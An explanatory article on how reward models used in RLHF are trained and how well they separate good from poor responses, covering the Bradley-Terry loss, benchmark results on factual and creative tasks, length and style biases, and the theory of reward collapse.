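# How well reward models tell good responses from poor ones across tasks and prompts, and whether they can judge expert work

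## What does it mean for a reward model to tell good responses from poor ones?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response to it, then scores the response. The prompt is what someone types into a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the response is the text it returns. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful explanation or a good story, but most people can say which of two attempts they like better. Developers therefore collect many of these comparisons, train a reward model to reproduce them, and use its scores where a human reader would be too slow or too expensive. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

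A reward model should score good responses higher than poor ones. How large the gap should be, and which other responses a good one should outscore, depend on how the model produces its scores and how developers use them.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two answers to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters the shorter blue wavelengths more. The other trails off into "it's basically just physics". An annotator marks the first as better.

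Annotators often do more than pick the better of two responses. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that allows no ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and train only on which response was preferred. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs.

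Comparing two responses can be easier than scoring one out of ten. As Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, a rater may be sure which of two responses is more accurate without knowing whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1. In some fields, such as mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, so nobody has to judge them. Training sets often mix pairs judged by people with pairs made by programs. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 109,000 pairs from four public collections, including one for mathematics and one for code.

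The label only ranks the two responses in a pair against each other, so the winner may be the less bad of two wrong answers. Zhao points out that if the losing responses are all obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse distinctions and miss subtle ones such as truthfulness, while pairs that are too alike produce noisy labels.

To build the standard kind of reward model, developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. They fit that number with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, and call the gap between the two scores d = r(A) − r(B), this becomes

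P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two responses have equal scores, the chance that an annotator prefers response A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. The formula can also be used to calculate the score gap from annotators' votes. If 70% of them prefer A, the gap that fits their votes is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Training consists of adjusting the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For one pair, with d now standing for the winner's score minus the loser's, the quantity to minimise is

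loss = −ln P(winner preferred) = ln(1 + e^(−d))

When a reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 for a tie and 2.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points lower, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model has in the wrong order. When annotators split 70 to 30, the average loss is lowest if the majority's choice scores 0.85 points higher. When they all agree, the loss has no minimum because widening the gap always lowers it a little more. Developers commonly stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Very long training on rankings also causes reward collapse, in which the scores for every prompt take on the same distribution.

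A fitted gap therefore measures how reliably people chose A. It reflects how much better A is only to the extent that people agree more when the difference is larger. They often do, but nearly everyone will prefer a clean answer to the same answer with one spelling mistake, even though the mistake matters little, and two very different stories may divide readers evenly because tastes differ. For Llama 2, Meta tried to restore the missing information about strength of preference by subtracting a margin from d inside the loss. If one response is rated 5 and the other 2, the margin is 3, and the scores have to be 3 apart before the loss falls to 0.69. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

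The loss also leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary for each prompt, as Zhao proves. If we add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt, the gaps between those scores stay the same, and so do the probabilities and the loss. The proof covers any shift that depends only on the prompt. A score of 3, for example, is also not a probability that the response is correct. Developers may need to add a calibration step on top of the reward model to get that probability, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

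### What developers do with the scores

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely in future. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model, to keep the language model from producing odd text that happens to score well. Zhao shows that if the algorithm worked perfectly, the odds between two responses would change by a factor of e^(d/β), where d is the gap between their scores and β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by about 2.7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by about 20. The size of the gap therefore matters a good deal, but adding the same constant to both scores has no effect.

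Best-of-n sampling is simpler and doesn't change the language model. The language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score, so the order of the others doesn't matter.

Developers also use scores to filter data, keeping good responses for later training. Lambert's lecture shows two ways to do this, using a grid of five prompts with four responses each. One is to take the best response to each prompt. The other is to take the five highest scores in the whole grid, which selects two responses to the third prompt (at 0.9 and 0.7) and none to the fifth, whose best response scored 0.6. The second method makes sense only if a response that scores 0.7 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 0.6 on another, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure this.

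### Scorers that write, and scorers that compare

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number without written reasoning. Some papers call it a discriminative reward model or a sequence classifier. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict or score. Chen and colleagues built one that first lists the differences between two responses and sorts them into material and immaterial, normally treating length and decorative formatting as immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, checks both responses against each criterion, and chooses the better response.

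An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted with grading instructions, so it does similar work without special training. The prompt in MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, instructs the judge to disregard the length and order of the responses, explain its verdict briefly, and end with A, B or a tie. The terms are used loosely, and the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) classes LLM judges as generative reward models. Scalar models need little compute but give only a number, while generative models show their reasons but, as *CAMEL* (2026) notes, need more compute the more text they produce.

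Scorers also differ in how many responses they judge at once. Pointwise scorers rate each response on its own, while pairwise scorers compare two. Scalar reward models learn from pairs but score pointwise. Many generative models and LLM judges work pairwise. A pairwise verdict doesn't include a score, so developers have to construct one to use the verdict in reinforcement learning. For instance, they can use the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict "A" when A is the new response and B is a fixed reference. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which can't happen when each response has a single numerical score.

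### Prompts with a right answer and prompts without one

A closed-ended prompt, such as "What is the capital of New Zealand?", has responses that are right or wrong. A list of correct answers would be enough to mark Wellington right and Auckland wrong, without any reward model. An open-ended prompt, such as "Write a short story about your best friend", has many acceptable responses that differ in quality by degrees. Preferences suit such prompts, and Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the same course that developers turn to them when no right answer exists.

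Many prompts involve both correctness and taste. In an example from Lambert's textbook, the user wants a short poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letters, but not whether the poem is good. A summary of a court ruling has to get the outcome right, but a correct summary can still be clear or muddled. Even the question about New Zealand leaves room for taste, since one reader wants only the word "Wellington" and another would also like a sentence on where the city is.

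The standard loss treats every pair as one winner and one loser, whether the responses name Wellington and Auckland as New Zealand's capital or tell two different stories. The score gap it favours depends on how annotators vote. Those who know the capital will all choose Wellington, so the loss always favours a larger gap. If they split 60 to 40 over two stories, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. In principle, the model could therefore learn wide gaps for facts and narrow ones for matters of taste. But with only one label per pair, it has to estimate the split from similar pairs.

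### Three abilities behind one accuracy figure

Researchers usually measure a reward model by its within-prompt accuracy, which is how often it ranks the better of two responses to the same prompt higher. Some tests use more than two responses. On most tasks in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing yields 25%. In both cases, the result depends only on the order in which the model ranks the responses.

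The table uses invented numbers to show what such a figure can hide. Suppose careful readers could place five responses on one quality scale from 0 to 10, and three reward models then scored them.

| Prompt | Response | Quality | Model with order, spacing and common scale | Model with order and spacing | Model with order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of New Zealand | "Wellington" | 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
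| Capital of New Zealand | "Auckland" | 0 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 0.8 |
| Story about a best friend | Vivid and well built | 8 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Story about a best friend | Competent but flat | 7 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Story about a best friend | Clichéd and unfinished | 4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

All three models have the first ability, ordering. Their within-prompt accuracy is 100%, meaning they score every better response above every worse response to the same prompt.

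The second ability is spacing scores in proportion to differences in quality, which the order-only model lacks. Its gap of 0.2 between Wellington and Auckland implies only a 55% chance that someone prefers the right answer, while its gap of 2.5 between the two better stories implies a 92% chance that someone prefers the better one. This distorts reinforcement learning. GRPO, a common algorithm, takes a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the standard deviation. The flat but competent story gets +0.39 with either of the other two models, so training makes that kind of story more likely. With the order-only model it gets −0.67, so training makes that kind of story less likely, even though the ranking of the stories is the same.

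Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, require a reward to both order responses correctly and space them correctly, which they call order preservation and margin awareness. They also give some evidence that a reward model can do well on the first without doing well on the second. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same small language model. The generative model was clearly better at ranking responses, but most of its lead disappeared when they used its verdict probabilities as rewards in reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that these probabilities track the model's confidence in its verdict, not how much better a response is, and often collapse when the model reasons in writing first. Wang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It used only one base model and measured the effect of the reinforcement learning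 on a single chat benchmark.

The third ability is placing responses to different prompts on one scale. The model with order and spacing but no common scale has exactly the same gaps within each prompt as the first model, yet it scores the unfinished story at 5.0 and the correct capital at 2.0. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the average score for each prompt, but it does affect filtering. A developer who keeps the three highest-scoring responses of the five gets Wellington and the two better stories from the first model, but all three stories and no capital from each of the others. An amount added equally to the scores of all responses to one prompt is called a prompt offset. *Poolwise* (2026) makes the general point that a prompt offset preserves the ranking within the prompt but can change which responses a developer selects.

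Benchmarks have begun to test the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Malik and colleagues include a set of prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on this set if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that scores red far above green, and green only just above brown, loses marks even though it ranks both correct answers above the incorrect one. Among the leading models in their 2025 results, the one with the best overall average, 84.1, scored 81.2 on this set, while another that averaged 80.5 scored 90.6.

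## How well do reward models separate responses on closed-ended and open-ended tasks?

On questions with a checkable answer, the best reward models usually pick the right response. On creative writing, ordinary scalar reward models often do little better than guessing, though models trained on comparisons of stories do much better. Accuracy depends only partly on the type of prompt. It also depends on how the better response differs from the worse one, and on whether the reward model's training data contained similar differences.

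### One good response among four

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are prompts that people typed into chatbots and that earlier tests had not used. In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so random guessing scores 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

The table shows the flaws Malik and colleagues put in the poor responses and the 2025 results of two very different scorers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model with eight billion parameters, had the best average. Malik and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, as an LLM judge.

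| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the poor responses | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | They stray from the request | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where a model should decline | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, next to several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
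| Mathematics | 183 | They reach the wrong answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break an exact rule in the prompt | 66.3 | 61.9 |

Many of the Focus prompts are open-ended, such as requests for writing, yet the Skywork model almost never fails on them. Malik and colleagues made the poor responses by having a language model alter each prompt slightly and then collecting answers to the altered version. These answers can be fluent, but they miss what the user asked for, which is easy to notice in both stories and factual answers.

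Following an exact rule, such as "Answer without the letter u", is as closed-ended as a task can be. A few lines of code could check whether each response follows the rule, but the Skywork model gets a third of these prompts wrong. With only 160 prompts, the margin of error is about 7 points, much smaller than the 32-point gap between the two domains.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher than the Skywork model in mathematics and 18 points lower in Focus. Judging a solution seems to draw on the ability to solve the problem. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, those built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model that is strong in mathematics, did better in mathematics than those built on Llama models ten times its size. In other domains the preference data mattered more. One set of preference pairs helped most with Focus and Safety, and another helped most with Factuality.

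In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) listed the Skywork model at 84.1, still near the top beside newer systems. In that comparison, a 32-billion-parameter judge with a set of rubrics scored 82.3, and two generative reward models of the same size scored 71.0 and 70.1. Averages from different papers are not always comparable, because some researchers change the test. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, which doesn't suit a judge that has to choose one best response, and sets aside 500 of the other prompts for development.

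A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how useful it will be for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's average RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

The link between benchmark scores and results is much looser for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one language model separately with each of 17 reward models, and those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark gave about equally good results. Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped because they came from a different family of language models than the one being trained. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model rather than simply download it.

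### Several answers that are equally right

The Ties domain, which includes prompts like the one about the colours of the rainbow, tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose a reward model gives red 4.0, green 3.5, blue 3.2 and brown 1.0. The right answers differ by at most 0.8, which is less than the 2.2 between the lowest of them and brown, so the model passes. If red had scored 6.0, the right answers would differ by up to 2.8, and the model would lose marks even though it still scored every right answer above brown.

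Such gaps matter in reinforcement learning. With red scoring 6.0, a language model would gain more reward by switching from blue to red than from brown to blue, so training would push it at least as hard towards always answering "red" as towards answering correctly.

Weak reward models also do worse on Ties than on the other domains. If a prompt has three right and three wrong answers, a random order puts all the right ones on top only once in 20 tries. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a standard reward model built on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters scores 44.4 on safety and 40.4 on mathematics, but 6.1 on Ties. Among strong models, the Skywork model with three billion parameters scores 96.0 on Focus, only 2 points behind the one with eight billion, but 67.7 on Ties, 13 points behind. A model can therefore become good at finding one clearly better response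 well before the gaps between its scores are in sensible proportion.

### Creative writing with the errors removed

In RewardBench 2, the poor responses all have a definite fault. To build WritingPreferenceBench, presented in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers at ByteDance and the open-source group M-A-P tried to remove such faults and leave only differences of taste. The benchmark has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, in eight genres that include fiction, poetry, advertising and internet humour.

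Twenty language models wrote the texts, and a filter discarded about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then rated the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 means creative and fit to publish, 2 means competent but predictable, and 1 means correct but formulaic. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better one, if the ratings were at least one point apart, and if no other difference, such as a large gap in length, could explain the preference.

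Guessing would score 50% on this test. The four scalar reward models average 52.7% over both languages and the 14 LLM judges average 53.9%, while the abstract of *Beyond Correctness* gives 81.8% for generative reward models. The paper concludes that current training mostly teaches reward models to find errors, and that judging taste may require a model to reason in writing before it decides.

The evidence that writing out reasoning helps is weak. The 81.8% is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which gets 73.3% in Chinese. The other two generative models get 56.8% and 62.5% in English. All three write out their reasoning, so reasoning can't explain the difference between them, and the weakest is the same size as the strongest. Reasoning didn't help the judges either, since OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got only 48.1% in English.

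The low average for the four scalar models also needs qualification. RM-Mistral-7B gets 62.6% of the English pairs right, which is clearly better than chance, since random guessing on 1,200 pairs would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poems well. Its English scores also match those of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to the decimal in seven of the eight genres and in the average, which suggests a copying error. Without those two models, the remaining English averages are 62.6% and 53.1%.

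*Beyond Correctness* also reports large differences between genres, with accuracies from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where nearly all the scores are multiples of one eleventh, so they probably represent 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11. Random guessing on 11 pairs would produce a score at least that far from 50% about once in 15 tries, and the benchmark covers 21 models, so chance could explain both extremes.

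The texts are also less closely matched in length than the abstract suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. A scorer that favoured longer texts might choose correctly on more than 50% of such pairs, which could account for part of the 81.8%. Length is less likely to explain the scalar models' poor results, because favouring longer texts should have raised their scores.

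The benchmark is therefore good evidence that several reward models and judges from 2024 and 2025 were poor at telling creative writing from competent writing. It doesn't show that scalar models can't learn the difference, because none of the four had been trained specifically on creative writing.

### Reward models trained on stories

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained scalar reward models on pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the better one.

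Votes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the two totals had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to have been posted after the loser, so that it had less time to collect votes. Winners were still longer in 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs to balance the number of longer and shorter winners. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 pairs of more recent stories for testing.

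After training, a scalar reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with the votes 78% of the time. An untrained Llama judge of the same size agreed 58% of the time, and the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed 73% of the time. A generative model trained to output only a verdict did about as well as the scalar model. When Fein and colleagues trained it to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, its accuracy fell to 72%, which is further evidence that written reasoning isn't the main thing that makes a model good at judging taste.

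The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on two larger sets with less filtering. Accuracy levelled off at 65% with 395,000 pairs selected without regard to posting time. It levelled off at 70% with 1.03 million pairs selected with regard to posting time but not length, and that model usually picked the longer story.

They then tested their best scalar reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. The workers preferred the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The reward model's lead is modest for a comparison between the two extremes of 64 stories. Stories by two similar language models may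 differ less than stories by different people, or the workers may have wanted other things from a story than Reddit users do.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect of training. Its test has 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so random guessing would pick the preferred story 25% of the time. The best scalar reward model without story training picks it 49.7% of the time, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, picks it 66.3% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, scores 53.5% as a judge and 75.0% after training as a reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Llama-3.1-8B improves from 24.3% to 61.4%.

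Several scalar models do worse than guessing, and one scores 14.9%. This is probably because existing reward models tend to favour machine-written stories, as Xia and colleagues found. For 509 of the prompts, a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the three rejected ones. A model that never chose the human story on those prompts and guessed on the rest would score about 14%.

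Part of the gain from training may have little to do with literary judgment. Tens of thousands of the training pairs compare a human story, or one that a language model wrote using a human story as a guide, with ordinary machine writing. A reward model can learn from these pairs to recognise human prose, which helps with 509 of the test prompts. Xia and colleagues had this problem when they first used human continuations of a story as the winners. The trained model scored below 30%, which they attributed to superficial differences in language that it could exploit. The final model still tends to select stories with very uneven sentence lengths, which are typical of human writing.

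The other 624 prompts have only machine-written stories. For 394 of them, four language models ranked the stories and people checked the rankings. An unrelated method of scoring stories with a language model agrees with 94% of the labels on these 624 prompts, but with only 54% on the prompts that include a human-written story. Some of the labels may therefore reflect how language models rank stories rather than how people do.

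Another experiment by Xia and colleagues avoids most of these problems. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, people ranked them, and different reward models each picked one as the best. People ranked the picks from Xia and colleagues' trained models below those from other reward models in fewer than 30% of comparisons.

### Does the weakness lie in the task or in the training data?

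Much of the gap between closed-ended and open-ended tasks comes from the training data. In LitBench, training on story comparisons raises accuracy from 58% to 78% for Llama models of the same size, although the trained model also gives a scalar score instead of a judge's verdict. It does this without written reasoning or a new type of loss function.

But the task probably sets a limit too. In LitBench, the best scalar and generative models both reach only about 78% accuracy. Generative models that output only a verdict hardly improve as they get larger, while those that write an explanation first do improve, but only to about 74%. We would expect a ceiling like this if the votes were noisy. On the safety prompts in RewardBench 2, the Skywork model is right 96.7% of the time, even though it has to choose among four responses. To know how much of the 22% error in LitBench comes from the reward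 models, researchers would need to know how often a second group of readers would agree with the first.

Results on everyday requests also depend on which reward model is used. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 language models by their answers to 500 ordinary prompts, once with each of two scalar reward models. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order. One reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scores 78.4 on RewardBench 2. The other was a private model from Arena, a company that collects people's votes on chatbot answers, and was trained on more than five million human comparisons.

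Arena publishes leaderboards based on those votes, so Li and colleagues compared them with both reward models' rankings of language models in coding, mathematics and specialist knowledge. The correlations were 0.85 to 0.87 for the private model and 0.25 to 0.54 for the Skywork model. The private model is also four times as large, and its training pairs may come from the same kind of votes as the leaderboards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of more data. Still, a reward model can do well on RewardBench 2 and rank language models very differently from human voters.

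### Length, polish and other stand-ins for quality

A reward model can fit much of its training data without learning what makes a response good. It can rely instead on features that often accompany quality, usually length, neat formatting and fluent prose. It will still pick the better response in a new pair as long as that response has more of these features.

RM-Bench tests whether reward models notice small differences in content when length, formatting and style obscure them, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). It covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, with three levels of difficulty for each item, according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

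The next table gives the results of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model from 2024, on several tests. The results on RM-Bench and on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, come from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The story result is for a slightly updated version of the model.

| Test | Guessing | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
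| RewardBench, reasoning | 50 | 96.1 |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 25 | 93.2 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 25 | 70.5 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 25 | 40.3 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 50 | 54.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | 50 | 53.2 |
| WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese | 50 | 51.2 |
| Stories from *StoryAlign* | 25 | 32.7 |

Mathematics and code problems have right answers, but the model does barely better on those in RM-Bench than on Chinese creative writing. Much of its 96.1% on the reasoning part of RewardBench must therefore come from something other than checking the reasoning. The wrong answers there may look worse than the right ones, or developers may have tuned their models to RewardBench, a popular test, which Malik and colleagues consider possible.

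Scalar models can overcome this weakness. *Skill-RM* reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from the same developers' next series, scores 92.8 on RM-Bench and 80.0 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is objectively more correct.

Fluency also influences model judgements of creative writing. Xia and colleagues grouped their prompts by the quality on which the preferred story had the largest lead. GPT-4o picks the preferred story 73% of the time when that quality is fluency, and between 63% and 68% of the time when it is coherence, creativity, characterisation or relevance. Polished prose is a poor guide to what readers like. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs from LitBench and found that the winning stories often had a twist or surprising humour, while many losing stories felt dry or confusing. Some losing stories had grammatical errors, but these did not generally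 distinguish them from the winners.

Reward models can also be biased towards short answers. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for pairs of responses on which reward models disagree. They collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with ten reward models, and rescaled each model's scores from 0 to 1. For every two reward models, they selected the ten pairs of responses whose score gap differed most between the models. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better response in each of the 450 pairs. In a sample of 200, its choices matched the majority view of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

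Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, came last in this competition, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%. These rates cover only pairs on which two of the ten reward models strongly disagreed. One of the two had to be wrong each time, and the ten rates average almost exactly 50%. The 24.9% means that Claude usually sided with the other model in these disagreements. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B could still be right about the great majority of ordinary pairs, on which all ten models agree.

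In three of the five examples printed by Luo and colleagues, a reward model scored a short answer higher than a more detailed one. One prompt is a question about what will happen if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth, but a Skywork model scored the shorter one higher, while Claude, the judge, chose the fuller one. Developers who train reward models not to favor length may sometimes overcorrect. Or the judge may reward thoroughness that not every reader wants, since it was told to look for depth as well as conciseness.

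Such pairs are still useful for training. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them, and its average score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8 to 59.9. Its score rose by 7 points on Ties and 4.5 in mathematics but fell by 5 in Focus.

Generative reward models give reasons that a reader can check, but their results in 2026 are mixed. RightDiff, the model from Chen and colleagues that lists the differences between two responses before judging them, scores 86.1 on RewardBench and 76.1 on RM-Bench. STEP-GRM, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained to judge one criterion at a time, scores 87.2 and 75.7 on the same benchmarks. Both have eight billion parameters and beat the generative models of about that size that they were compared with on RM-Bench. The RightDiff paper describes its model as better than all open-source reward models, but its comparison doesn't include the Skywork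 model that scores 92.8 on RM-Bench. Some generative models are also very uneven across tasks. JudgeLRM, for example, scores 86.4 on the mathematics part of RM-Bench and 54.2 on the chat part.

Writing out reasons doesn't stop a model from using shortcuts, because it can pick a winner by length or style and then produce reasons to match. Chen and colleagues found signs of this when they rewarded RightDiff only for correct verdicts. Its accuracy rose from 84.2 to 85.4 on RewardBench but fell from 73.5 to 71.8 on RM-Bench, where style is a worse guide. The rate of correct verdicts that lacked the right supporting evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. When they also rewarded the model for listing differences that matched those in a reference assessment, that rate fell to 5.1%, and accuracy rose to the final model's 86.1 on RewardBench and 76.1 on RM-Bench. A language model wrote the reference assessments,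 so the rates of unsupported verdicts depend on which differences that model picked out as important.

Tests of STEP-GRM show the same pattern on pairs with written human feedback. Training on verdicts alone raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of judgments on single criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. Adding training signals for the choice of criteria and for each of these judgments raised the two figures to 76.7% and 65.8%.

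## Why can training on rankings give every prompt the same spread of scores?

After long training on rankings, a reward model can put responses in the right order but leave gaps between their scores that don't depend on the prompt. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) named this effect reward collapse in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*. They argue that responses to the question about the capital of New Zealand should score either high or low, while responses to the request for a story about a best friend should cover a continuous range. They found that late in training, the scores had the same distribution for every prompt.

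### One problem for every prompt

Suppose an annotator ranks n responses to a prompt from best to worst. Let r₁ be the score of the best response, r₂ the score of the second best, and so on down to rₙ, with every score between 0 and 1. For each prompt, training maximises the sum

Σ U(rᵢ − rⱼ), taken over all pairs in which response i ranks above response j

The function U, which Song and colleagues call the utility, converts the score gap between a better and a worse response into a credit that always grows as the gap widens. If U is the log-sigmoid, U(z) = ln(1 / (1 + e^(−z))), the sum of these credits is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed.

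If the reward model is flexible enough to give any response any score, it can maximise the sum for each prompt separately. This means finding n numbers between 0 and 1, in descending order, that make the sum as large as possible. The problem involves only the ranks of the responses, not the text of the prompt or responses. The best n numbers therefore depend only on U and n, so any two prompts with the same number of ranked responses end up with the same set of scores.

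Theorem 1 states the result with one extra term. If yᵢ is the response that the annotator ranked in place i for prompt x, then at the maximum

r(x, yᵢ) = rᵢ* + c(x)

The numbers r₁* to rₙ* are the same for all prompts, and c(x) is an offset that depends on the prompt and cancels out of every gap between scores. The offset can vary only if the limit of 1 applies to the distance between a prompt's highest and lowest scores. If each score has to lie between 0 and 1, the best response always gets 1 and the worst always gets 0, so the offset cannot vary. The gaps are the same in both cases.

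The numbers are also unique if U is strictly concave, meaning that each further increase in a gap adds less to U than the one before. The log-sigmoid is strictly concave, but a straight line isn't. With U(z) = z and five responses, the third-ranked response can have any score without changing the sum.

### Four ranked responses

The choice of U decides what the common pattern looks like. The table gives the best scores for four ranked responses under four choices.

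| U(z) | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1/z | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid of z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid of 4z | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

With U(z) = z, the six gaps add up to 3r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − 3r₄. The first two scores have positive coefficients, so they rise to 1, and the last two fall to 0.

When U(z) = −1/z, U goes to negative infinity as the gap z between two scores shrinks to zero, so the scores have to spread out. The problem is symmetric between top and bottom, so if the third score is a, the second must be 1 − a. The sum is then −(1 + 2/a + 2/(1 − a) + 1/(1 − 2a)), which is largest when a is about 0.32.

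The log-sigmoid of z gives the same scores as the straight line, but narrowly. Its slope at a gap of z is 1 / (1 + e^z), which is 0.50 at a gap of 0 and 0.27 at a gap of 1. If the scores are 1, 1, 0, 0, lowering the second score slightly widens its gap to the best response, which raises the objective by 0.50 per unit. But it also narrows the gaps to the third and fourth responses, which lowers the objective by 0.27 per unit each, or 0.54 together. Since the objective falls overall, the second score stays at 1.

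Multiplying the gap by 4 changes this balance. The slope is now 2.0 at a gap of 0 and 0.07 at a gap of 1, so lowering the second score reduces the total loss until the score reaches about 0.70. This is equivalent to using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with scores that can run from 0 to 4, where the best values are 4, 2.8, 1.2 and 0. With a wider range, the best values become almost evenly spaced. For a range of 0 to 20, they are 20, 13.3, 6.7 and 0.

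None of these patterns suits both kinds of prompt. If two of four answers to a factual question are right and two are wrong, scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 describe them perfectly. The scores for −1/z separate the two right answers by 0.32, almost as much as the 0.36 between the weaker right answer and the better wrong one. Those evenly spread scores are sensible for four stories that decline steadily in quality, where 1, 1, 0 and 0 would erase the difference between the best story and the second best. A developer can choose the pattern by choosing U, but the same pattern then applies to every prompt.

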